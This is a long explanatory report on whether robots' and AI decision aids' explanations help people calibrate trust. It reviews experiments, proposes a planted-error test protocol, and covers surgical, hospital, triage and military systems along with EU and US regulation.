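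The review also states that explanations can impair people's ability to detect a machine's errors, citing *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021). In these experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with help from a simple statistical model. Those who could see the model's inner workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. However, they saw an interpretable model in full, and Afroogh and colleagues exclude interpretable models from their criticism. The experiments are evidence against showing people too much detail, but they provide little evidence about the effect of giving a short reason for one decision.

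The strongest of the three claims is that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested this with 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations did increase reliance on both, the same pattern as explanation A. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The harm therefore depended on whether the explanation gave people a way to notice the error.

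The review reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they received biased advice with explanations. It gives no figure for the same advice without explanations, so readers cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice.

### Results across many experiments

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find that explanations affect trust more reliably than they affect decisions. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people performed better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but no better than with the same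 kind of advice without explanations.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest analysis of joint performance, covers 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to this result.

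These analyses mostly cover software that gives advice on a screen, not robots. They also average over explanations of very different quality. If half of the explanations in a set of studies made trust much more accurate and half made it much less accurate, the average effect could be small. The results are poor evidence that explanations are useless, but they remove any reason to assume that a new one will help. A supplier who claims that a new explanation helps should have to test that claim.

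### Telling people about limits beforehand

A system's reasons can persuade people too easily, so telling them about its weaknesses seems likely to help. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 members of the British public and an AI system that looks for skin cancer. Each participant judged 15 of the system's predictions, and for each one saw a skin image, a score for how likely melanoma was, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction.

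Participants first received one of five introductions. One contained no examples, and three contained examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or both. The fifth also disclosed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the system's actual performance on the cases they had seen.

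Showing confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference. The disclosure had a small, inconsistent effect. Compared with the introduction without examples, it changed people's ratings of individual predictions, but it had no significant effect on trust in the system as a whole after the researchers allowed for differences between participants. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either.

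The set of cases that people happened to see mattered much more than the introduction. It accounted for about 31 per cent of the variance in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introduction added about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. But the system's accuracy differed between sets, so the distance between rating and accuracy would have differed too, even if everyone had given the same rating throughout. The set accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variance in the ratings themselves, which suggests that much of the 31 per cent is a result of how the researchers calculated calibration.

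Participants also rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. These ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so people barely distinguished the three. Adding more trust questions to a questionnaire may therefore just measure the same thing again.

Participants in this study never had to accept or reject a prediction, so it measured their opinions rather than their reliance. Because they all saw the same explanations during the task, the study provides evidence about introductions but can't show whether explaining each prediction helps. For a robot, it suggests that a general warning in the briefing, such as "the camera is unreliable in low sun", will not be enough to make a medic doubt the robot's unreliable decisions later.

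### When explanations do help

Explanations improve decisions most clearly when the teammate can check them faster than she could solve the problem herself. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. When checking was as much work as solving the maze, people had little reason to check. This fits the finding that sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers. A medic who can see 40 metres ahead can easily check the explanation "Track blocked by fallen tree 40 metres ahead", but a commander watching a map cannot.

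The explanation also has to vary with the case. Wang and colleagues contrast their robot with the automated aid in a 2003 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues. People in that experiment learned beforehand why the aid might make mistakes, and they then trusted it more, even when it did not deserve it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation excused the aid's errors because it did not help people recognise them. Their own robot's confidence figure gave people a reason to doubt particular verdicts.

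Revealing a limit therefore helps if the robot does so when it makes a decision that the limit affects. If the robot reports "Camera facing the sun; no people detected, but detection is poor," the medic knows to check that building herself. A general warning that "the camera sometimes misses people" applies to every building, so it does not help her choose which to check. The tester should check beforehand that the robot can detect when glare is affecting its camera.

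### A test protocol

A buyer or a unit could use the following test to find out whether a robot's explanations help their own people. The example is the supply robot, but a hospital could run the same test with a delivery robot and nurses.

Before anyone sees the results, the unit should choose which decisions it cares about, such as whether to follow the robot on a detour, and how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake. Otherwise, the supplier can pick whichever measure gave the best result.

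The testers then plant errors. They might lay a dark tarpaulin across the track so that the robot detects an obstacle that isn't there, or cover one of its sensors. The robot's own software should produce the explanation from the false data, because an explanation written by a person would not show what the robot would report when it is wrong. A careful teammate should be able to catch some of the errors but not others. People who follow the robot into an error that nobody could have noticed have not necessarily overtrusted it.

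Participants should be the people who will work with the robot, and they should first receive the same training they would get before using it. During practice, they should see the robot succeed at least once and fail at least once, so that the test does not just measure their surprise at its first mistake. A few will guess that the testers have planted errors, so the testers should ask about this afterwards and check whether those participants behaved differently.

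Time pressure has to be realistic, because a person with a minute to think can check the robot's reason, while someone with four seconds can only accept or ignore it. The testers can measure how long the decision takes in a field exercise and allow the same time in the test. The medic should also have a casualty or a convincing dummy to treat. Virtual reality can provide smoke and noise without danger, but the testers have reason to repeat at least part of the test with the physical robot, because the results of the two evacuation studies differed. A safety officer must be able to stop the robot at any moment.

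The testers assign people at random to three groups:

| Group | What the robot tells them at a detour | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | "Turning left." | Shows how far people trust the robot without reasons |
| Real explanation | "Turning left, track blocked." | Shows what the explanation adds |
| Misleading explanation | "Turning left, shorter route", when the route is not shorter | Shows whether people respond to the content or to the mere presence of a reason |

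All three groups hear the same voice at the same moments, so the robot's speaking cannot explain a difference between them. If people follow the robot just as often with misleading reasons as with real ones, they are probably treating any reason as a sign of competence. In that case, the unit should change the explanation or the training before it uses the robot. The testers must tell the misled group the truth afterwards, since they may later work with the same robot.

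For every decision, the testers record whether the robot was right, whether the person followed it and how long the person took. They can also ask for a trust rating after particular right and wrong decisions, and check understanding with a practical question, such as which sensor the person would check next. As in the skin-cancer study, they can pay a bonus for accurate estimates of the robot's performance, so that nobody gains simply by expressing high or low trust.

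Smaller effects take more people to detect. Suppose each person meets one planted error, and 60 per cent would follow it without an explanation. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a test with about 40 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 30 per cent. Having the same chance of detecting a fall to 45 per cent takes about 170 per group. Planting several errors per person reduces the number of people needed, but it also makes them more suspicious than they would be in the field.

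Finally, the testers adjust the result to the robot's real error rate. In the invented example, the robot was wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If it is wrong in only 2 per cent, and people still follow the same shares of right and wrong recommendations, the total loss over 1,000 recommendations is 316 units without explanations, 229 with A and 158 with B. Explanation A is now better than none, because the robot makes few errors for it to make worse. This holds for error rates below about 5 per cent.

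This calculation probably makes A look better than it is, because people who rarely see a robot fail tend to stop checking. The test should therefore include a long run of correct recommendations before at least one of the planted errors. The unit should also repeat the planted errors after any software update that changes how the robot makes or explains decisions, because people will carry over their trust in the old version.

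## Explaining robot decisions in healthcare

Most hospital robots decide less for themselves than the medic's supply robot, so they have less to explain. Most medical robots that adapt as they work are still research projects. Much of the evidence on how clinicians use explanations comes from studies of software that gives advice or sorts patients on a screen.

### What medical robots decide for themselves

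In most robotic surgery, a surgeon at a console controls the instruments throughout. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) places these systems at level 1 of a six-level scale of surgical autonomy. At level 5, the highest, no surgeon is involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, another 2026 review, reports that 86 per cent of the surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are at level 1. Another 6 per cent are at level 3, where the robot performs a task itself while a surgeon supervises.

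Reviewers do not apply the levels consistently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, also from 2026, puts most commercial systems at level 0. Gumbs and colleagues put bone-milling robots at level 4, which the thoracic review reserves for systems that carry out complete procedures with little human help. A hospital will learn more by asking which actions a robot can take without approval, and what it can change once it has started, than by asking for its level. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* describes a similar move towards rating autonomy task by task.

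Robots that already cut or burn tissue by themselves have little to explain during the operation, because the reasons for each movement are in a plan that the surgeon can question before the machine starts. A milling robot, for example, removes bone to make room for an implant only after the surgeon has approved the plan and matched it to the patient's anatomy. The lasers that reshape the cornea and the machines that deliver radiosurgery work in much the same way.

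Soft tissue moves and stretches, so a robot that works on it must make decisions that nobody approved beforehand. In a 2022 experiment, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot joined sections of intestine in four pigs and placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, published in 2026, still describes this as the most advanced preclinical example. In clinical use, surgeons keep authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover, according to *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review.

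Hospital delivery robots are more autonomous in everyday use. Staff tell a robot such as Aethon's TUG or Diligent Robotics' Moxi what to carry and where, and it finds its own way along corridors and around people. Its decisions are mostly about routes and timing. Robots that guide blind people make similar decisions while a person holds on to them, but they are still largely experimental.

### The gallbladder experiments

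*SRT-H* (2025), from Johns Hopkins University, describes the closest system to a surgical robot that makes its own decisions. The robot performs one part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery. The researchers trained it on about 18,000 demonstrations with more than 30 pig gallbladders, then tested it on eight others outside the body. It succeeded on all eight without anyone intervening in its movements. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that a person still had to reload the clips and change the instruments.

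Eight successes in eight attempts are weak evidence of reliability. A robot with a true success rate of 63 per cent would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of the same result. In living patients, the robot would also have to handle bleeding and breathing, and its wrist cameras were too bulky for the ports used in keyhole surgery.

SRT-H consists of two neural networks. The high-level network processes images of the scene and produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a flag that selects between them. The low-level network moves the instruments according to the selected instruction. In one recording, the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and the high-level network issued a correction to clip only one.

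This design lets a surgeon correct the robot in plain language. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help*, the robot responds to spoken commands from the team, such as "grab the gallbladder head". Surgeons can also override it by touchscreen.

The instructions could serve as a running account of what the robot is doing. They are more trustworthy than a description written afterwards, because the low-level network acts on them. A surgeon who saw the correction flag come on would know that the robot had detected a problem. But she couldn't tell from "move the right gripper away from me" whether the robot had missed its target or mistaken one tube for another. ZME Science reports that the team was still working on uncertainty estimates that would show when the robot might be confused. Nobody intervened in the eight operations, so they did not test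 whether a surgeon would notice a mistake in time to stop it.

Newer systems make the steps easier to explain. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026) presents a robot for removing damaged tissue, and points out that SRT-H leaves the conditions for moving from one step to the next inside a learned planner. In AGRO-SUVIDE, each skill has explicit conditions that must hold before and after the robot uses it, based on camera images and instrument positions. A program can report which condition failed, much as it can with a behaviour tree.

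*SurgeCount* (2026) takes a similar approach to counting surgical sponges at the end of an operation. When a grasp fails, the robot detects the failure at the end of that step, returns to a safe position and tries again. This process leaves a record that staff can check. Its developers do not intend the robot for work on moving tissue during an operation.

### What the surgeon, the nurse and the patient need

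The same robot may have to explain its decisions to a surgeon with seconds to act, a nurse coordinating several jobs, and a patient with days to decide. The examples and figures in this table are invented.

| Listener | Decision | What the explanation must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Take over now or let the robot continue | Whether it has stopped, what it cannot establish, and what each instrument is holding | "Stopped before cutting. Duct and artery unclear. Left gripper holding gallbladder." |
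| Coordinating nurse | Wait, send a person or reorder the work | What has changed, the new arrival time, and which other jobs it delays | "Lift 2 out of order. Blood for theatre 4 now due 10:25. Ward 6 medicines will follow." |
| Patient | Accept, refuse or ask for a surgeon to do it by hand | What the robot decides alone, who can stop it, its results in people, and the alternatives | "The robot will place the clips and cut. Your surgeon can stop it, and took over in 9 of the last 200 operations." |

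When a robot stops during gallbladder surgery and the surgeon has to take over, she needs to know where its instruments are as much as why it stopped. If she doesn't know that a gripper is pulling on the gallbladder, she may release the gripper and tear the tissue. The robot should stop before it starts to explain. It can explain in more detail how it identified the duct once the tissue is safe.

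A nurse needs to know if a delivery robot has changed the order of its deliveries, but seldom needs to know why it went around a trolley. Changing the order is a decision about patients, because if the robot takes medicines to the nearest ward first, a patient in another ward may wait longer for pain relief. The robot should therefore give the new delivery times and the rule behind the order, and let the nurse change the order.

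The best-known experiment on robot advice to ward staff is *Robotic Assistance in the Coordination of Patient Care* (2018), by Matthew Gombolay and colleagues. On a labour ward, the resource nurse assigns patients to rooms and nurses. The researchers trained software on experts' decisions to recommend these assignments, then gave nurses and doctors good and poor recommendations through either a robot or a computer. The software only gave advice, even when a robot delivered it, and people made the final decisions.

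Participants accepted 90 per cent of the good recommendations. They wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice at similar rates whether it came from the robot or the computer. When the quality of the advice changed partway through, people who received it from the robot adjusted their reliance more appropriately. These results are some evidence that a robot's body does not by itself cause overtrust among people who know the work. But the experiment did not compare recommendations with and without reasons, so it doesn't show what an explanation would add.

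A patient under anaesthetic cannot respond to anything the robot does, so the explanation has to come before she consents. She needs to know which decisions the robot makes and which the surgeon makes, and to see evidence from people rather than pig organs. In a first human trial, she should be told that no such evidence exists. A description of neural networks is of little use to her. If the robot does something unplanned, she should get an account of it afterwards, based on the robot's log.

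### Triage with a software agent

The most direct evidence on explanations under clinical time pressure comes from a simulation of triage, the process of deciding which care each patient gets. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment, which took place in November 2020. Seven Dutch health professionals shared the work with a software agent, not a robot, during an imaginary pandemic. Patients arrived quickly, beds were scarce, and people who waited got worse. The team assigned each of 16 patients per round to intensive care, an ordinary ward or treatment at home.

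After a round alone, the professionals worked under three divisions of authority:

- The agent gave advice and the person made every decision.
- The agent sorted most patients itself and passed moral dilemmas to the person, for example when two similar patients needed the last bed. The person could change who decided about each patient.
- The agent made every decision, using values that the person had stated beforehand. The person could watch and ask for explanations but not intervene.

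Depending on the division, the agent explained its confidence, the patient details that influenced it, or why it preferred one option to another. In interviews afterwards, all the professionals called the explanations useful, but they had hardly used them because they felt they had no time. One who had watched the agent decide alone said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients."

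Some of the professionals also trusted the agent too much. When its advice differed from their own opinion, many took this as a sign to change their minds, because they assumed the advice reflected what other doctors would do. The researchers had built it from the choices of ten people without medical expertise, who had judged the patients as if beds were unlimited. A single line telling the professionals where the advice came from might have been the most useful explanation.

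People mostly opened an explanation when they disagreed with the agent. This is a sensible way to save time, but if the agent and the clinician make the same mistake, the clinician has no reason to open the explanation and the mistake goes unchecked.

The agent's scoring rule shows how a true explanation could hide an important part of a decision. When the agent made decisions itself, it gave a patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. If the professional had chosen to give some groups priority, it then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of age, profession, gender and family situation. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, if a bed was free, and a score from 1.5 to 2.5 meant a ward. A severely ill patient who lost points on all four factors would score 2 and go to a ward, while a patient with average symptoms who gained points on all four would score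 3 and go to intensive care if a bed was free. The message "assigned by medical need and your stated values" would be true of both decisions, but it would not reveal that the values had put the less ill patient ahead of the severely ill one.

The professionals felt most in control when the agent only advised. When the agent decided alone, they felt no control and little responsibility, even though it was following their own values. The sample was very small, and one person missed a round because of a technical fault. Everyone also tried the three arrangements in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected their opinions.

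### Measuring control over the agent

In a follow-up, *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure control instead of relying on interviews. In February 2021, they collected data from 21 people without medical training who played physicians. They used the same kind of task and the same three divisions of authority, this time in random order.

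The researchers split meaningful human control into three components. Subjective control is how much people feel in control and how content they are with the decisions afterwards. Normative control is how closely the team's decisions follow official guidelines. An ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience judged beforehand which decisions would comply. Moral control is how closely decisions match the person's own values, which the researchers collected with a short questionnaire.

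Teams followed the guidelines in 54 per cent of decisions on average. They did so most often when the person and the agent divided the patients between them, and next most often when the agent advised the person. People working alone followed the guidelines least often, and the agent working alone did not do significantly better. More patients also survived when the agent advised the person or the two divided the patients than when the agent decided alone.

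Participants who could not intervene at all rated their control about as highly as those who made every decision, and ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, but a hospital should not accept a questionnaire as proof that its staff can control a robot. It should also test whether they can stop the robot when it makes a wrong decision.

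The other measures have weaknesses too. The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. A participant who kept an intensive care bed for someone sicker could therefore break a guideline and still do more good. The measure of moral control failed, with scores close to zero in every condition. The researchers blame the questionnaire, which asked about values in the abstract instead of having people choose between patients. When the agent decided alone, compliance depended on the scoring rule its designers had given it, so a better rule might have closed the gap.

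The study did not compare giving explanations with giving none. It supports leaving hard cases to people, as in Verhagen and colleagues' firefighting experiment, but it doesn't show how the agent should explain this division of work.

### Explained advice in critical care

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) directly compared explained and unexplained software advice in a simulated triage study, *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*. Between December 2021 and June 2022, they gave each of 32 critical care physicians in Vienna the records of 59 real patients. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of survival in intensive care, saw the software's estimate, and gave a second estimate. They then chose between intensive care and palliative care.

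The physicians believed that they were working with two AI systems. Both gave the same predefined estimates, but one also showed a graphic of the factors that had supposedly influenced it. The researchers measured the effect as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − software's estimate)

A physician who starts at 60 per cent, sees advice of 40 per cent and moves to 54 per cent has moved three-tenths of the way towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.3. Physicians gave the advice a median weight of 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. They ignored the advice in 30 per cent of cases and typically moved halfway towards it in the rest.

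The median change was only four percentage points, but that can matter to a patient on the borderline. In the researchers' statistical model, a patient with an estimated survival of about 51 per cent had an even chance of getting an intensive care bed, and four more points of estimated survival would raise that chance to about 64 per cent.

The explanations could not have helped anyone make a better decision, because the researchers generated all the values in the graphic at random and some of the factors were fictional. The result therefore shows only that this uninformative explanation did not make physicians rely more on the advice, and a faithful one might still have an effect. Weight on advice also measures how far physicians shifted their judgments toward the advice, not whether those judgments became more accurate.

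In February 2023, at least eight months after taking part, the physicians who still remembered the systems rated their trust in the system that gave reasons at a median of 7 out of 10, and in the other at 4. The random reasons had not affected their decisions, but had left them with the impression that the system was more trustworthy. A hospital that chose between suppliers by asking staff which system they trusted could easily pick the wrong one.

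*Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a thesis from Radboud University, studied advice that was systematically wrong. Participants did simulated triage with an advisory agent that was either biased or unbiased. They failed to resist the bias or correct for it in the team's decisions. The agents gave no explanations, so the experiment did not test whether explanations would help. An explanation that listed the patient's age or profession as a factor might have exposed the bias, but the professionals in van der Waa and colleagues' study would probably have been too busy to read it.

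### Spoken explanations from a guide robot

A blind person who follows a robot depends on it physically and cannot look ahead to check what it says. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken explanations with a real four-legged robot in an indoor hallway. Of the 12 participants, two were blind or visually impaired and ten were sighted people wearing eye masks. They held a rigid handle on the robot's back while it led them past chairs and pedestrians.

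A camera system identified obstacles, and a planner supplied the route. A language model turned this information into messages of up to eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right." Each participant made two trips under each of three conditions.

| Condition | What the language model received | Interval between messages | Trust (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | The latest camera detections | 3 seconds | Not significantly different from the others | 3.30 |
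| Obstacles and route | The latest detections and the planned path | 3 seconds | 3.81 | 3.74 |
| Frequent updates | Detections from four frames and the planned path | 2 seconds | 3.49 | 3.26 |

Trust differed significantly across the conditions overall. But after correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in trust between the obstacles-and-route condition and the frequent-updates condition was no longer significant (p = 0.063), while the difference in satisfaction was still significant (p = 0.038). The model also used a different amount of camera history in the frequent-updates condition, so the lower ratings may not be due to frequency alone. The study had no condition in which the robot stayed silent, so it can't show that explanations raised trust.

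Young and colleagues emphasise the very high correlation (0.949) between satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the robot, but this does not show that trust was calibrated. If one person gave 5 for both satisfaction and trust on every trip, and another gave 2 for both, the correlation would be perfect whether the robot's messages were all true or all false. The researchers did not compare trust with how well the robot had guided each person. Participants also answered both sets of questions in the same questionnaire, so a generally good or bad impression of the robot could have raised or lowered both ratings.

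The robot sometimes announced a turn that did not exist, and one participant complained that its words and movements did not match. Its camera system did not recognise walls or support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. A message such as "path clear ahead" could only mean that the robot had detected none of the objects it could recognise.

Both visually impaired participants trusted the robot more because it sounded definite, and one said "it wasn't guessing." But the language model had instructions to be brief and received no information about how certain the detections were, so its definite tone was not evidence that the detections were accurate. A safer message would be "No chairs or people detected; walls not checked." This fits the eight-word limit and gives the person a reason to keep a hand or cane out.

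The two visually impaired participants differed from many of the sighted ones. They did not report being overloaded by the frequent updates, and they preferred words such as "near" to distances in metres. They also liked to hear about an obstacle twice, once in advance and again when it was close. Two people are too few to settle a design, but their answers suggest that designers should not choose one based on tests with sighted people wearing eye masks.

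### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an independent assessment, which would include most surgical robots. Article 13 requires the maker to design the system so that the hospital can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, known risks and measures for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to explain its output.

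Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, guard against relying on it automatically, and override or stop it. Neither article requires a robot to state a reason for every movement. But an explanation does little to meet Article 14 if the surgeon can't take it in before the robot cuts.

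These duties will apply later than the Act originally required. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these articles would not apply to them directly. Manufacturers should check whether that proposal has become law before planning around the 2028 date.

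Articles 13 and 86 give patients less than they give hospitals, because Article 13 concerns information for the organisation that uses the system. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. It covers uses that are separately listed as high-risk, such as triage, but not a surgical robot that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

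Under US federal law, software that advises clinicians may fall outside the definition of a medical device, and so outside FDA regulation, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and it meets other conditions. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, describes how the agency applies this test. Software for time-critical decisions does not qualify for the exemption because a clinician may not have time for the review. A robot that cuts tissue is a medical device even if it explains its decisions well.

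The FDA's recommendations for devices that use AI are broader and not binding. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles it issued with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024, advises makers to consider who needs information, at what point in their work, and in what form. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends telling users how a device uses AI, how well it performs and what its limits are. A maker could follow all these recommendations with good labels and a good manual, and the robot might still give the surgeon no useful message when it stops.

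### Clinical validation or explanation

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations cannot justify trust in an individual decision by software that reads medical images and records, and that thorough validation in different groups of patients is a better safeguard. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a diagnosis, but not what the software detected there, so clinicians assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. The explanation method can also fail and give a strange explanation for a correct diagnosis.

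The triage studies support much of this, since clinicians under pressure did not read the explanations and the physicians in Vienna remembered a system that gave random reasons as the more trustworthy one. Medicine also already relies on autonomous devices that act without explanation. Gumbs and colleagues point out that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators sense, decide and act on patients for years with no clinician involved. Nobody can consider the reasons for a defibrillator's response when it detects a dangerous rhythm, so all the assurance has to come from testing beforehand and checks afterwards.

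A surgeon supervising a surgical robot still has to decide whether to intervene. She can learn from a trial how often the robot succeeds, but not whether it is about to fail. This limitation matters more in longer procedures. If a robot gets each step of a 17-step procedure right 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete only 84 per cent of operations without an error. In the other 16 per cent, someone or something has to notice the error and recover from it, and the surgeon cannot work out from the overall success rate which step to watch.

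At that moment, a warning may help the surgeon more than the kind of explanation that Ghassemi and colleagues criticise. If the robot reports a failed check with the message "Duct and artery unclear", she can look at the screen and judge for herself. She doesn't have to trust the robot's account of how a neural network recognises a duct. Their objection still applies if the robot produces the message by an untested method.

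The message therefore needs to be validated along with the robot. Testers could adapt the planted-error test for the supply robot. Surgeons would supervise the robot as it operated on realistic tissue with planted faults, such as a hidden artery or a clip that has not closed. Some surgeons would receive only an alarm, while others would also receive the reason for it and the position of the instruments. The main result would be how many faults each group caught before the robot made an irreversible cut.

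## Explaining robot decisions in military operations

The less time people have to act, the less they can use an explanation given in the moment, so more of the explaining has to happen during planning, training and later review. Soldiers searching a road for bombs can stop and study a robot's report before anyone moves, but an air-defence crew may have only seconds to decide whether an object on its radar is a missile.

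| Task | What a mistake can cost | Time to respond | Most useful time for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting and bomb disposal | The lives of soldiers who follow the robot | Minutes or more | When the robot reports |
| Uncrewed aircraft flying with pilots | A collision, or an aircraft missing when the pilot needs it | Seconds to minutes | In the simulator and the debriefing, with a few words in flight |
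| Air defence | The crew's own lives, or a friendly aircraft | Seconds to a few minutes | When the unit sets the system's criteria, and after each engagement |
| Force against targets on the ground | The lives of civilians or friendly troops | Seconds to days | Before a person approves a target, or when a commander sets the weapon's limits |

These times are approximate. The medic following the supply robot usually has time to ask a question, but not if the robot leaves the track under fire.

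### Scouting and bomb disposal

When a robot reports a bomb, it can send a picture for a specialist to judge. A report that it found nothing is harder to check, so that report should list the areas the robot couldn't see and the kinds of device it can recognise.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone finds 90 per cent of the devices in its view, and that 50 of every 1,000 stretches of road contain one. If it can see all the ground, it misses five. If bushes hide a fifth of the ground and devices are equally likely everywhere, it misses the ten under the bushes and four of the other 40, or 14 in total. In both cases, the drone reports "nothing found" for the stretches where it missed a device. If it added "one-fifth of the verge hidden by bushes", the soldiers would know where to send a ground robot.

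The British government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* describes a trial of such drones. The trial's technical lead points out that explosive threats change constantly. A detection rate from last year's tests may therefore be wrong for this year's explosive devices, so the briefing should list the types the testers used.

The experiments closest to scouting are Wang and colleagues', which involved searching a building, and Kox and colleagues', which involved a detour to a drop zone. In both, participants sat at computers and worked with simulated robots.

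### Planning advice for commanders

A commander choosing between plans has time to read an explanation. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* summarises research that Tim Miller led with Australian defence funding. His team used theories of how people understand complex situations to decide which parts of a planning agent's reasoning to present to military commanders. In a series of experiments, people allocating resources with the agent's help performed better and trusted it more when it explained its decisions.

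The better performance suggests that people were right to trust the agent more, but the summary gives no sample sizes and doesn't separate the results for good and bad advice. A military buyer would need to see the results for bad advice on their own. Miller's team has since begun a three-year project on maritime intelligence, where analysts must judge both a decision and the information behind it.

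Software can also produce more plans than anyone can read. In US Air Force experiments in 2025, two companies' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*. Even if each came with a good explanation, a commander could read only a few.

The software has to choose which plans to show the commander, and it needs to explain that choice too. A useful summary might be "Three of 300 plans shown; the others take longer or put more aircraft at risk." The commander can then ask for a slower plan that keeps a reserve. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team responsible, said that in the next experiment the machines would show the risks, gains and losses of each course of action.

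### Delegating triage to software that shares a medic's priorities

A medic might need fewer explanations from software if she knows it would prioritise casualties as she does. In the Moment, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, tests whether people are willing to delegate battlefield triage to software that shares their priorities. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a score for how closely the software's decision-making matches that of a trusted person. DARPA hopes to use this score to establish appropriate trust. The programme studies decision software rather than robots, but *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes a drone that other researchers are designing to help medics with triage.

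The software company Kitware built one of the systems. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), a language model scores each option against attributes such as a medic's priorities, and a separate statistical model turns the scores into a recommendation. The language model also writes out its reasoning. The scores and their weights would explain the recommendation more faithfully than this written reasoning, because the statistical model uses them to choose.

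McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. The researchers measured four attributes:

- how far a person puts casualties who were to blame for the situation behind others
- how far they favour their own unit
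- how much they protect their own safety
- whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have

The medical staff then reviewed decisions by software that matched their own priorities to different degrees.

Closer matches brought higher trust, but the relationship was weak. With several attributes at once, the correlation was 0.23, so the match accounted for about 5 per cent of the variance in trust. When participants had to choose between the matched software and an unmatched baseline, they chose the matched software 85 per cent of the time. They could not keep the decision or give it to another medic, so this result shows which software they preferred, not how willing they were to delegate.

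The programme's next phase, on cybersecurity, uses the same number with a different meaning. Kitware writes that DARPA wants people to delegate 85 per cent of decisions to AI, up from 60 per cent. This target has the same flaw as a target for higher trust, because a team could reach it by delegating decisions that the software gets wrong.

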